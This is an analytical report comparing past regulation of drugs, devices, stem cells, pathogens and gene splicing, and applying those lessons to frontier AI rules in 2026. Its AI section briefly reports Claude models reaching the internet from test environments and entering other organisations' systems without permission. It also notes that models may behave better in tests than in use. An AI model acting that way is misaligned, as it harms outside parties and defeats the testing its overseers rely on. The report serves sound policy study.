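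They distrust the comparison with adult and animal stem-cell research because scientists could move into that research when money for embryonic work was short. But that shift would have made the gap look larger, and the gap is smaller. Perhaps the policy discouraged American stem-cell research in general, or the United States was losing ground in the whole field for other reasons.

The policy alone does not easily explain the 2001 figure. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so scientists had started the work behind most 2001 papers before the August announcement. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, and acknowledge that uncertainty, rather than the funding rule, may have caused much of the damage.

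American output was also somewhat below the expected level before 2001. Compared with the 1999–2000 average, it was about 45% lower in 2002–03 but only about 5% lower in 2004–07. The estimates for 1999 and 2000 are imprecise, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but on this comparison the recovery looks nearly complete.

Output at the top 25 American universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then returned almost to the expected level, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Among the top universities, Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, had about $50 million in support from donors by 2006, and kept the restricted work apart from its federally funded laboratories. Papers with both American and foreign authors also held up better, falling only in 2001, while papers with only American authors fell much further.

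### Counting the stem-cell papers themselves

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They searched a large database for papers about human embryonic stem cells, rather than following citations, and found 1,847 published between 1999 and 2010. They compared each country's share of these papers with its share of papers on other stem cells and on RNA interference. They also grouped countries outside the United States by whether their rules on embryonic research were flexible or tight. A paper with authors in several countries counted for each of them.

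| Share of the world's papers | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with tight rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

American scientists' share of embryonic stem cell research was at least as large as their share of the two other fields. Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research, apart from a short lag in the early 2000s.

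The ten countries with tight rules, which include Germany, France, Italy and Japan, produced less than half the share of embryonic stem-cell papers that their other stem-cell work would suggest. Many made some of the research itself illegal, so private money could not replace public money as it could in the United States. Israel and Singapore, which had flexible rules, each produced 4% of the embryonic papers but only 1% of the papers in each of the other fields.

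Sorting countries this way takes some judgement, and Moon and Cho put Japan among the permissive countries. But even without Japan, the nine remaining countries with tight rules wrote only 7% of the papers on embryonic stem cells, against 19% of those on other stem cells. A more serious problem is that countries where many voters object to embryo research probably have both stricter laws and fewer scientists who want to do it, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap comes from the law.

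### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from timing. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 embryonic stem-cell papers worldwide in the first five years after Thomson's breakthrough, about 2% of their total. Even if American scientists had written none of the 42, the American share for the whole period would hardly have changed. Furman and colleagues estimated each year separately, so a slump in 2002 and 2003 is clearly visible in their results.

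The two studies also counted different things. Furman and colleagues counted papers that cited the founding stem-cell papers, which measures how widely scientists drew on the breakthrough. The other study measured how many scientists worked on human embryonic stem cells, by counting only papers that reported such work. American scientists had published 442 of the citing papers by the end of 2001. Most of these cannot have reported work on the cells, because the other study found so few such papers worldwide. They presumably include reviews and studies of animal cells.

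Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012) write in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* that there is debate over how to measure the policy's effect, and their own work found that the American contribution stayed high. Moon and Cho relay their explanation that the United States seems to fall behind when one counts papers citing Thomson's 1998 article, but not when one counts papers that create or use the cells.

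Both studies are consistent with a delay of a few years followed by recovery. The narrower count, which is better evidence on whether the policy caused a lasting loss, found none. The citation study is better evidence on the early years, although some of the slump it found began too soon for the policy to have caused it.

Neither study is conclusive about the worldwide frontier. Furman and colleagues found no detectable change in worldwide stem-cell output relative to RNA interference, but their margin of error was so wide that they could have missed a 40% fall.

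### The part of the field that the policy targeted

Bush's policy ruled out federal money for creating new cell lines but still allowed it for studying how existing lines develop into other cell types. Moon and Cho therefore looked at these kinds of work separately. Fewer than a tenth of the 993 papers they found on human embryonic stem cells from 1998 to 2008 were about creating lines.

| US share of papers | 1998–2001 | 2002–05 | 2006–08 |
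|---|---|---|---|
| Creating new lines | 25% (2 of 8) | 14% (5 of 36) | 27% (30 of 110) |
| All human embryonic stem-cell research | 22% | 30% | 31% |
| RNA interference | 47% | 39% | 34% |

The American share fell where the policy applied and rose elsewhere. If Americans had written the same share of papers on new lines in 2002–05 as of papers in the whole field, they would have produced about 11 instead of 5, so the measured loss is about six papers. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty, but a few papers more or fewer would change the result.

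American scientists who created stem cell lines relied heavily on colleagues abroad. Four of the five papers they published in 2002–05 had a foreign co-author. Over the whole period, 70% of American papers on new lines had one, compared with 37% of those on how the cells develop and 23% of those on RNA interference. Foreign co-authors of the papers on new lines also tended to come from countries with looser rules than the United States. China and Britain each raised their share of this work by about 17 percentage points after 2001, then lost some of the gain when the Americans recovered.

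The policy might also have affected which cells scientists studied. Most research, in the United States and elsewhere, uses a handful of lines, especially those that Thomson derived in 1998. Many people blame the Bush policy because it steered federal money towards old lines. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* questions the scientific basis for this claim. Foreign laboratories did not depend on NIH money, so their preference for the same few lines must have other causes, which could have influenced American laboratories too.

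### Who replaced the federal money

In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research, and several other states set up smaller programmes. Vakili and colleagues report that the states provided $250 million for human embryonic stem-cell research in 2007. The NIH spent about $88 million on it in the 2008 fiscal year. State money thus came to exceed the federal money it was supposed to replace.

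Stem cell publications rose sharply after 2007 in the five states that had started funding the research in 2005–06, and fell in states that never funded it. California accounted for 30% of American papers and Massachusetts for 12%. State funding plausibly contributed to the rise, but states with strong laboratories also had the most reason to fund them, so part of the difference might have appeared without the funding.

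State money came too late to start the recovery. New Jersey was the first state to award research grants, in December 2005, but the citation study shows American output rising from 2004. Private donors and foreign partners probably drove the early rebound, with the states contributing more later. Furman and colleagues warn that replacing federal money in this way may work only for a small field and a few rich institutions. The federal government spent only about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, which a few wealthy donors could match.

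Companies may also have reacted to the policy, though it did not restrict their spending. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, counted the treatments made from living cells that companies began to develop. American companies started 26 in 2002 but 10 in 2005, while foreign companies rose from 5 to 24. By 2006 American companies were ahead again. Huang and Jong argue that university research supplies companies with ideas and expertise, so a cut in public funding also discourages private projects.

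They also found that 92% of American projects started in 2001–03 failed, compared with 85% of foreign ones. That group included only 52 American projects, so the gap amounts to about four extra failures. The American disadvantage in those years was still statistically significant after adjusting for differences between companies and projects.

Most cell therapies, however, did not use embryonic cells, and more than 40% of the projects in the sample used the patient's own cells. A limit on a small part of federal spending seems too weak to have more than halved new American projects across the industry, unless investors took it as a sign of stricter limits to come. Investors also lost much of their enthusiasm for biotechnology shares after 2000, which could have hurt American companies more than foreign ones.

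### Security laws for dangerous pathogens

Unlike the stem-cell policy, which took money away from research, the pathogen laws added requirements while Congress was greatly increasing funding. Before 2001, a US laboratory had to register with the government only if it shipped or received one of a list of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters, investigators could not get a complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess such agents without a legitimate purpose and barred some people, including those with serious criminal convictions, from handling the listed ones. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register, submit their staff to security checks and accept inspections. Morse (2015), who works for the federal agency that helps run the system, reports in *Pathogen Security* that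 more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval by the end of 2012.

The main study of these laws is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010). It examined papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws do not cover, for comparison. Morse reports the following results for the number of papers divided by American research funding.

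| Papers per $1 million of funding | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (comparison) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues describe this as a two- to five-fold increase in the cost of research on these agents. If part of the increase came from a general rise in costs that also affected *Klebsiella*, the extra increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. But Graber reports in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the figure for the comparison bacterium did not change, in which case the reductions would need no adjustment.

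Even the lower figures probably overstate the laws' effect. Funding grew very quickly after the attacks, and papers take time to appear. Suppose a field receives $10 million a year and produces 100 papers a year, each two years after the money arrives. If funding jumps to $50 million, the field still produces 100 papers in each of the next two years, so papers per million dollars fall from 10 to 2 although no laboratory has become less efficient. Such a dip would fade once funding settled. Some of the new money may also have gone to work that yields few papers, such as animal tests, which Morse names as a growing expense. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Anthrax was the weapon in the attacks, so its funding and the kind of research funded probably changed most, which could explain why its figures fell so much further than Ebola's.

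The laws certainly burdened research. In a survey from 2004–05, about 40% of researchers said they had used research money for security upgrades. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists told the study's leader, Elizabeth Casman, that the paperwork had doubled the time their work took. An Army virologist told Grant that in 1998 she got clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month. By 2010, newcomers waited six to nine months just to enter the lower-security laboratory where they train for it. The Army had added its own rules, so the federal laws caused only part of that delay.

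The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola still rose after 2002. More scientists entered the field, though more of them also left. Critics had expected scientists to leave in large numbers and a few institutions to control access to the pathogens, but CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that neither happened. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists grew for Ebola. For anthrax it shrank, but only in research that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria. Restrictions on shipping samples would be expected to reduce collaboration in research that did.

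The laws thus seem to have made each piece of research more expensive, while extra funding more than made up for it. Nobody knows how many papers the same money would have produced without the laws. A study of German output might help, since Germany left its laws unchanged after 2001, but it had no comparable rise in funding to separate from the effect of the rules.

The public benefit is just as hard to measure. Laboratories sent the authorities 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010, none of them involving theft, but there are no equivalent reports from before the laws to compare them with. The Justice Department also concluded that the anthrax in the letters came from a federal laboratory, so the greatest danger may be people who would have passed the checks. In a later survey, 93% of scientists agreed that the government should regulate these agents. The rules have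 been hard to relax, though. *Trimming tiers* notes that the government has changed its list of the most dangerous agents only twice, both times to add one, and has published no criteria for removing one.

### The 1974 pause on gene splicing

Scientists sometimes limit research themselves. In 1973 American biologists reported a way of joining DNA from different organisms and copying it in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain of these experiments until someone had assessed the risks. The request had no legal force, but researchers seem to have respected it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the risk. In 1976 the NIH turned these principles into rules for the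 scientists it funded, and it began to relax the rules a few years later.

The pause lasted about seven months for most of the experiments, but its effect on the growth of knowledge is hard to measure. Scientists in every country observed the pause, so no country can serve as a comparison, as Britain did for the 1962 drug law. The technique was little more than a year old, so there is no earlier trend to extend. Only a few laboratories were using it, and seven months is no longer than the usual wait between an experiment and its publication.

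A lasting effect could also be invisible in publication counts. If the number of papers on gene splicing doubled every year, a seven-month delay would leave each later year's total about a third lower than it would otherwise have been. But the curve would look exactly like that of a healthy field that had started seven months later, so nobody could tell the two apart from the counts.

There is better evidence on the rules that followed, because some scientists worked around them. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria took its experiment to a high-security laboratory in Britain because the American rules were so demanding. The company Genentech succeeded first, using genes built from chemicals, which the rules restricted much less. The FDA approved Genentech's insulin in 1982, only nine years after the first reports of gene splicing. But many people wanted insulin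 and several teams were racing to make it, so this example is weak evidence about less popular lines of research that the rules may have ended.

The benefits are equally uncertain. No known epidemic or serious accident came from the early experiments. The safeguards may have prevented one, or the danger may have been small from the start, as many biologists had come to believe when they pressed the NIH to relax its rules.

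## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Regulation had a measurable effect in all seven cases, but researchers used different metrics and the evidence is uneven. The table gives the main results and separates effects on one country from effects on the worldwide frontier.

| Rule | Yardstick | Size of effect | How long it lasted | Where | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
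| US drug law, 1962 (tighter) | Research cost of a new drug | Grabowski and colleagues: up 1.8- to 2.3-fold | At least until 1970; Britain's own law blurs later years | United States, and probably the worldwide frontier | Fair: Britain as comparison, little earlier data |
| Faster US reviews, 1992, and breakthrough designation, 2012 (looser) | Drugs in development; time to application | Chorniy and colleagues: one more drug per disease category for each 78 days saved. Chandra and colleagues: time down 23% | Rules still in force | Mostly earlier US launches | Weak for reviews, fair for breakthrough drugs |
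| US devices moved from Class III to II (looser) | Patents; devices submitted | Rogers: up 140% and 315% | Persisted for years | United States at once, and probably the frontier later | Strongest of the seven, but only 12 device types |
| Long cancer trials | Trials per type and stage of cancer | Budish and colleagues: 8.7% fewer for each 10 points of five-year survival | Throughout 1973–2011 | Worldwide | Fair: blood cancers as comparison |
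| Trial rules in Europe, 2004 (tighter), and China, 2015 (looser) | Trial applications; share of world trials | Hartmann: from +5% a year in Italy to −5% in Britain. China's share: from 8% to 29% | Disputed in Europe; still rising in China | Mostly one region | Weak: no good comparison group |
| EU halt on GM crops, 1998–2004 (tighter) | Field trials | European Commission: down 79% | Only partial recovery by 2007 | Europe, and perhaps consumer crops worldwide | Weak: public opposition grew at the same time |
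| US limits on stem-cell funding, 2001 (tighter) | Papers | Furman and colleagues: 35–40% below the expected level. Vakili and colleagues: no significant loss overall | Mainly 2001–2003 | United States | Good, but part of the fall began too early |

In most cases the rules were hardest on those with little money or experience. The number of companies launching new drugs more than halved after 1962. Europe's trial directive hurt universities and charities more than companies, and American universities outside the top 25 recovered only partly in stem-cell research. Lighter device rules helped newcomers most. Rogers checked whether these were old companies under new names by sampling 20 makers of spinal implants that entered after the FDA relaxed its rules in 2008, and only one was a subsidiary. The pathogen laws were an exception because they did not concentrate research in a few institutions,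 perhaps because Congress was adding so much money.

### Whether the rule touches the slowest step

A drug spends years in trials and months in review, so a rule that adds trials should hold back new drugs more than slow reviews do. The 1962 law required controlled trials and roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Faster reviews after 1992 mainly brought earlier American launches. Chorniy and colleagues' estimate suggests a much stronger response to faster reviews, but it is hard to reconcile with the cancer evidence. Among devices, patenting rose far more after moves from Class III to Class II, which usually removed the need for clinical trials, than after moves from Class II to Class I, which removed a step of about ten months.

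A short delay can be expensive if a product has a short commercial life. Stern found that the first device in a new category waited 7.2 months longer than its followers. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports her estimate that this used up 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself, which implies only three to four years of exclusivity. A drug with 12 years on sale under patent would lose about 5% of that time to the same delay.

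Europe's halt on GM crops does not fit this pattern. Ministers did not restrict laboratories or field trials, so no step of the research became slower, yet field trials fell by more than anything else in the table. Companies had little reason to test a crop they might never be able to sell. Uncertainty about future rules may also explain the early fall in American stem-cell output.

### Whether money or work can go elsewhere

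American stem-cell scientists could turn to private donors, state governments and colleagues abroad. Vakili and colleagues found that between 2002 and 2010 these scientists worked with co-authors from countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with co-authors from countries with tight ones. The ratio in the comparison fields was 1.5. Vakili and colleagues also cite Dominique McMahon's interviews in China, India and Brazil, in which several people said that American reluctance gave their countries a real chance in regenerative medicine. A limit in one country can draw other countries into a field, which makes a lasting effect on the worldwide frontier less likely.

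Drug companies also moved early tests abroad after 1962, but they still had to satisfy the FDA before they could sell in the United States, and a trial in London had to produce much the same evidence as one in Boston. Moving abroad therefore does much less to help a company escape rules on what it may sell than to help a researcher escape rules on how or where to do research.

European academics show a different limit. The directive governed how they ran trials, but a university hospital cannot move abroad to escape it.

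### How large the regulated market is

Companies can ignore a small country's sales rules, but not those of a large market. After 1962, American companies launched fewer new drugs in Britain as well as at home, and crop developers may hold back seed until the main importers approve the grain.

Coronary stents are harder to explain this way. The United States was a large market with stricter rules than Europe, yet four out of five stents on sale in Europe never reached it. Their makers evidently thought it worthwhile to sell in Europe alone. These stents accounted for only 23% of European use, but European approval required little testing, so a stent could recover its costs even with modest sales. The size of the closed market matters most when a product is expensive to develop and needs worldwide sales.

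GM crops followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Farmers worldwide nearly tripled their plantings of GM crops between 2002 and 2012, despite Europe's resistance, because the main farm traits had enough buyers outside Europe. Crops designed to appeal to shoppers had poorer prospects without European shoppers.

### How mature the technology is

Loosening the rules should be safer for older technologies, whose faults are better known. Rogers calculates that over 80% of the device types still in Class III are more than 30 years old, his rough threshold for a safe move to Class II. But the FDA chose the least risky types to move, so some of the old ones may still be in Class III because they are dangerous.

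The gains from looser rules follow the opposite pattern. After a move from Class III to Class II, patenting rose most for the youngest device types. A regulator who waits until a technology is well understood therefore avoids some injuries but gives up part of the innovation. Rogers did not find this link between age and patenting for the move from Class II to Class I.

Rules don't always affect young technologies the most. The 1962 drug rules had a large effect on an established industry, and it lasted longer than the effects of restrictions on two newer technologies. Gene splicing was little more than a year old when the 1974 pause began, but the pause was short and voluntary, and the NIH later relaxed the rules that followed. The FDA approved insulin made with the technique in 1982. Human embryonic stem cells had been available for less than three years when Bush limited funding, and American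 research on them also recovered. A technology's age helps more in judging how dangerous it is to loosen rules than in predicting the damage from tightening them.

### The long decline in drugs per research dollar

All the drug cases took place during a much larger decline in the productivity of drug research. In 2012 Scannell and colleagues named this decline "Eroom's Law", spelling "Moore" backwards because Moore's Law describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Over the same period, DNA sequencing and several other research tools became far cheaper.

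A hundredfold fall in productivity is nearly seven halvings, or one every nine years. Based on the British comparison, the 1962 law raised costs 1.8- to 2.3-fold, which accounts for about one of those halvings. Without the law, productivity would still have fallen 43- to 56-fold.

The timing also points to other causes. According to *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery*, companies produced about ten new drugs per billion dollars in the 1970s and fewer than one by 2000. Most of the decline therefore came after the law took effect, and it continued into the years when the FDA was reviewing drugs faster.

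Regulation may account for more than one halving, because regulators can demand more evidence without any new law. Grabowski and colleagues cite estimates that two out of three drugs failed in human testing in the 1950s, and more than nine out of ten by the early 1970s. Either stricter standards or harder diseases could have caused that increase. Grabowski and colleagues also cite Pettinga of the drug company Eli Lilly, who argued that better toxicology would have made testing more expensive under any rules, because companies wanted to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations. The refitted version of Baily's equation would attribute about three halvings to the 1962 law, but it is too unstable to rely on.

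Scannell puts more weight on the success of earlier drugs. When a good drug loses its patent, copies often sell for about a tenth of the price, so a new drug has to be better than a cheap medicine that already works. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Companies therefore move from diseases with good treatments to harder ones, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease.

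Tests in infected animals reliably predicted which antibiotics would work in people, but researchers have no comparably good laboratory test for drugs against Alzheimer's disease or many advanced cancers. Scannell argues that a test's accuracy matters more than the number of compounds a company can put through it. This would explain how research tools could become so much cheaper while drugs became more expensive.

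Another cause on his list overlaps with regulation. In the 1950s and 1960s doctors tried drugs on patients with a freedom that would horrify people today. That may have been a very productive way to find medicines, but law and medical ethics have since ended it. Nobody has estimated how much of the decline came from the law and how much from changes in doctors' own attitudes.

The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell, drawing on a 2020 analysis by Ringel and colleagues, describes a modest recovery. Until then, the FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year, and the number has since roughly doubled, with 37 in 2022 and 46 in 2025. But each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies work more on rare diseases. Scannell credits genetics, which helps researchers match a drug to the patients whose disease it can treat. The breakthrough designation may have helped sustain the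 recovery but cannot have started it, because Congress created the designation only in 2012.

These figures are rough. Scannell compares the data to a "Frankenstein's monster", stitched together from sources that changed over time. The figures also count a modern approval the same as one from 1960, although the modern one rests on far more evidence. Some of the apparent decline therefore reflects companies having to know more about a drug before they sell it.

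The long decline also affects how to read Peltzman's forecast of 41 new drugs a year without the 1962 law. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) gives an average of 40 a year before the law, so Peltzman was in effect forecasting that the rate would stay about the same. With new drugs per research dollar halving every nine years, companies would have had to double their research spending every nine years to stay at 40. They did increase spending severalfold, so the forecast is possible, but it depends on spending continuing to rise fast enough to offset the decline.

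### Weaknesses the studies share

Economists mostly study rules that they already suspect of having an effect. Furman and colleagues write that the ideal policy change for their method should raise an important theoretical question or have "a potentially important impact on cumulative research", and that it should come as a surprise on a clear date. These conditions make for good studies, but they favour dramatic changes. The method cannot measure a rule that becomes slightly stricter every year, because the change has no clear date. Such gradual tightening may be part of the reason for the long decline in drug productivity. Averaging the published results would probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary rule, although researchers do publish small effects, as Vakili and colleagues did for stem cells.

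Even the best-designed studies rely on few events. In an earlier draft of Rogers's device study, summarised in Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, patents rose by 15 a year from a base of 8 after a move to Class II. The current estimate is a rise of 11.6 a year from a base of 8.3, or 140%. The main sample has only 12 device types, so a few changes to the data can shift the estimate that much.

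Tightening a rule may also not simply reverse the effect of loosening it. If the FDA moved Rogers's devices back to Class III, a 58% fall in patenting would undo the 140% rise, because the fall would start from a higher base. Patenting might not fall that far, since the new companies would already have staff and products. Part of the first surge in submissions came from shelved devices, which companies can release only once. Activity can also recover slowly after a restriction ends, as European field trials did after the halt on GM crops. Looser rules can even reduce innovation, as Mulligan found for generic drugs.

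Finally, nobody keeps a record of drugs that companies never tried to invent. Budish and colleagues note that such missing projects are hard to distinguish from projects that had no market or no scientific basis. Researchers therefore rely on a comparison group, such as British laboratories or blood cancers, and they underestimate the loss if the rule also discourages work in that group. The benefits of regulation are just as hard to count, because the data don't show how many patients a dangerous drug would have injured if the company had not abandoned it after early tests.

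## Which findings carry over to frontier AI

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, faces far lighter rules than new drugs do. In May 2026 the White House was studying an order under which new models would reach the public only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Whether such a rule would slow AI as the 1962 law slowed drugs depends on how closely models resemble drugs, and they differ in several ways.

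### The rules in late 2026

The order that Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before the models go to selected partners. One clause rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump had postponed the order less than two weeks before signing it, over fears that it would weaken America's lead in AI.

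The National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Iris Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises this because the same agency sets and applies the threshold, with nobody outside to catch its errors. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September.

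On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a safety accord with Trump. Under its four layers of control, each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees the other three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It refers only vaguely to future laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

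The European Union's AI Act has placed binding duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, test a model, order changes and have the model withdrawn, according to an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. But a company does not need the EU's permission before it releases a model, so this is not an approval regime.

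Enforcement has begun with regulators questioning AI providers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

China comes closest to an approval regime. Since 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment before offering a generative model to the public, as Abiri describes.

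### How a model differs from a drug

A drug spends about nine of its ten and a half years of development in human trials. AI development has no such step, so testers don't have to wait for patients to respond to treatment and can put thousands of questions to a model in a day. The 1962 law raised the cost of new drugs mainly by making companies run trials. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue more generally that the main cost of an approval regime comes from the experiments rather than the regulator's decision. A proof-of-safety rule for AI would therefore delay releases by however long the proof took.

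Nobody knows how long that would be, because there is no agreement on what would count as proof. Drug regulators know where most harm comes from. They can look for liver damage, for example, and estimate how often it happens from thousands of patients. The worst harms from AI may never have happened before, so there may be no rate to estimate. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

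A regulator in this position might approve a model after a month or keep asking for more evidence for years. Medical devices give some idea of the effect on companies. The first device in a new category waited a third longer for approval than later ones, apparently because the FDA had not yet said what it wanted.

An AI model is also harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug's molecule stays the same from the first trial to the last prescription, but developers update their models often, sometimes weekly. Customers also change them by training them further on their own data or connecting them to other software, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that each change can alter the risk. If every change needed approval, even a 30-day check would be unworkable. If no changes needed approval, a company could get a mild version approved and strengthen it later. European law on GM crops created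 a smaller version of this problem by requiring a new authorisation for a cross between two approved plants. The American route for moderate-risk medical devices, where a company shows that its product is equivalent to an older one, might suit small updates better.

Unlike an unapproved drug on a shelf, an unreleased model can write its developer's software and help design the next model. It can also do damage. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents too. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented any of these. Carpenter and Ezell add that thieves could steal a finished model, and ask whether approval should apply earlier, to large training runs or to the data centres that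 host them.

AI may be easier to regulate than drugs in one respect, because only a few companies train frontier models and training takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice and report it. This may not last. Abiri cites figures showing that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. A rule that covers three companies at first could cover dozens a few years later, unless the regulator keeps raising the threshold.

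### Rules on release and rules on training

A model is useful before anyone buys it, so a rule requiring review before release can have a very different effect from one requiring an equally long review before training. Suppose a company needs six months to train each new model and starts on the next one as soon as the rules allow. The table shows the month customers get each model.

| Rule | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
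|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| One-month review before release | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Ten-month review before release | 16 | 22 | 28 | 34 |
| One-month review before the next training run may start | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Ten-month review before the next training run may start | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |

A review before release makes customers wait longer for each model, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next. The company still finishes its models in months 6, 12, 18 and 24, so the frontier inside the company moves as fast as before. If the review instead comes between training runs, the delays add up. A one-month review then cuts the pace by a seventh, and a ten-month review cuts it by more than 60%.

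The example leaves out that developers pay for training partly from sales and partly from investors who expect sales, so a long enough delay would eventually slow research too. The prospect of never being able to sell would slow it more. Europe's halt on GM crops left field trials legal, but they still fell by 79%.

Release rules on AI have so far delayed products more visibly than research. Abiri reports that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months in 2023 during the security assessment. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 but in the EU only in March 2025, partly because of a dispute over European privacy law. Meta kept training new models in the meantime. Both cases are more like that of coronary stents, which reached American patients later than European ones, than that of the 1962 law.

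A one-month delay can still matter in a fast market. If a new model leads its rivals for six months, a 30-day review uses up about 17% of that time, close to the 16 to 21% that Stern estimated for the first device in a new category. But a review shortens a company's lead only if its rivals avoid the review, because if every developer waits a month, their models still come out in the same order.

The next table matches the main kinds of rule that governments might apply to AI with the most similar case.

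| Rule for AI | Closest case | What happened there | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short government check before release | FDA reviews after 1992 | Earlier American launches, weak evidence of more research | The FDA shortened an existing wait, whereas the check would add one |
| Proof of safety before release | 1962 drug law | Research cost of a new drug roughly doubled | No agreed test of a model's safety |
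| Open-ended block on release in one region | EU halt on GM crops | European field trials collapsed, but farm crops spread elsewhere | Developers can keep using unreleased models |
| Security checks on laboratories and staff | US pathogen laws | Research cost more, but output rose with funding | Companies would pay, not the government |
| Pause on large training runs | 1974 pause on gene splicing | About seven months, no measurable lasting effect | Much more money at stake, and less agreement among researchers |
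| Limits on chips | US limits on stem-cell funding | A slump of a few years, then recovery | Money is easier to replace than chips |

The comparison with the pathogen laws is probably most useful for rules on internal use, because those laws governed work inside laboratories. AI companies are spending heavily, as Congress was when it passed those laws, so they could probably pay for audits and security checks without falling far behind their plans. The gene-splicing pause is a poor guide to a pause on AI training, because few laboratories had the technique at the time and nobody was selling products made with it.

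Delay also depends on how many reviewers an agency has. The FDA's drug reviews sped up as its review staff grew to about 2,500. The EU's unit for evaluating AI models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies. A staff of 36 might manage a few new models a year, but if a government asked them to approve every update, they would soon have a backlog like the one at China's drug agency before 2015.

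Market size and the age of the technology also matter, though the cases give less guidance on them. GM grain is hard to keep out of a single market because it gets mixed in transit, but a developer can switch a model off in one country, so a European rule need not delay access for Americans. However, frontier models are expensive to train, and permanently losing a market as large as the EU or the United States would leave less money for the next one.

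Chatbots are a young technology that came into wide use only in late 2022. Among medical devices, lighter rules brought the largest rise in patenting for the youngest types, and also the largest rise in the share of serious injuries. If AI is similar, strict rules would reduce innovation more now than later, but testing would also prevent more harm now.

### The debate over a drug-style regulator

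Carpenter, who has studied the FDA for much of his career, doubts that its approach fits AI yet. He and Ezell think the hardest problems are enforcing tests and restrictions, and the lack of an established way to tell whether a model could cause a catastrophe. But they do not consider the idea hopeless. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let the government act only against products already on sale. Approval before sale came decades later, after statistics and pharmacology had improved. AI rules might develop similarly, with registration and incident reports supplying the knowledge that a later approval regime would need.

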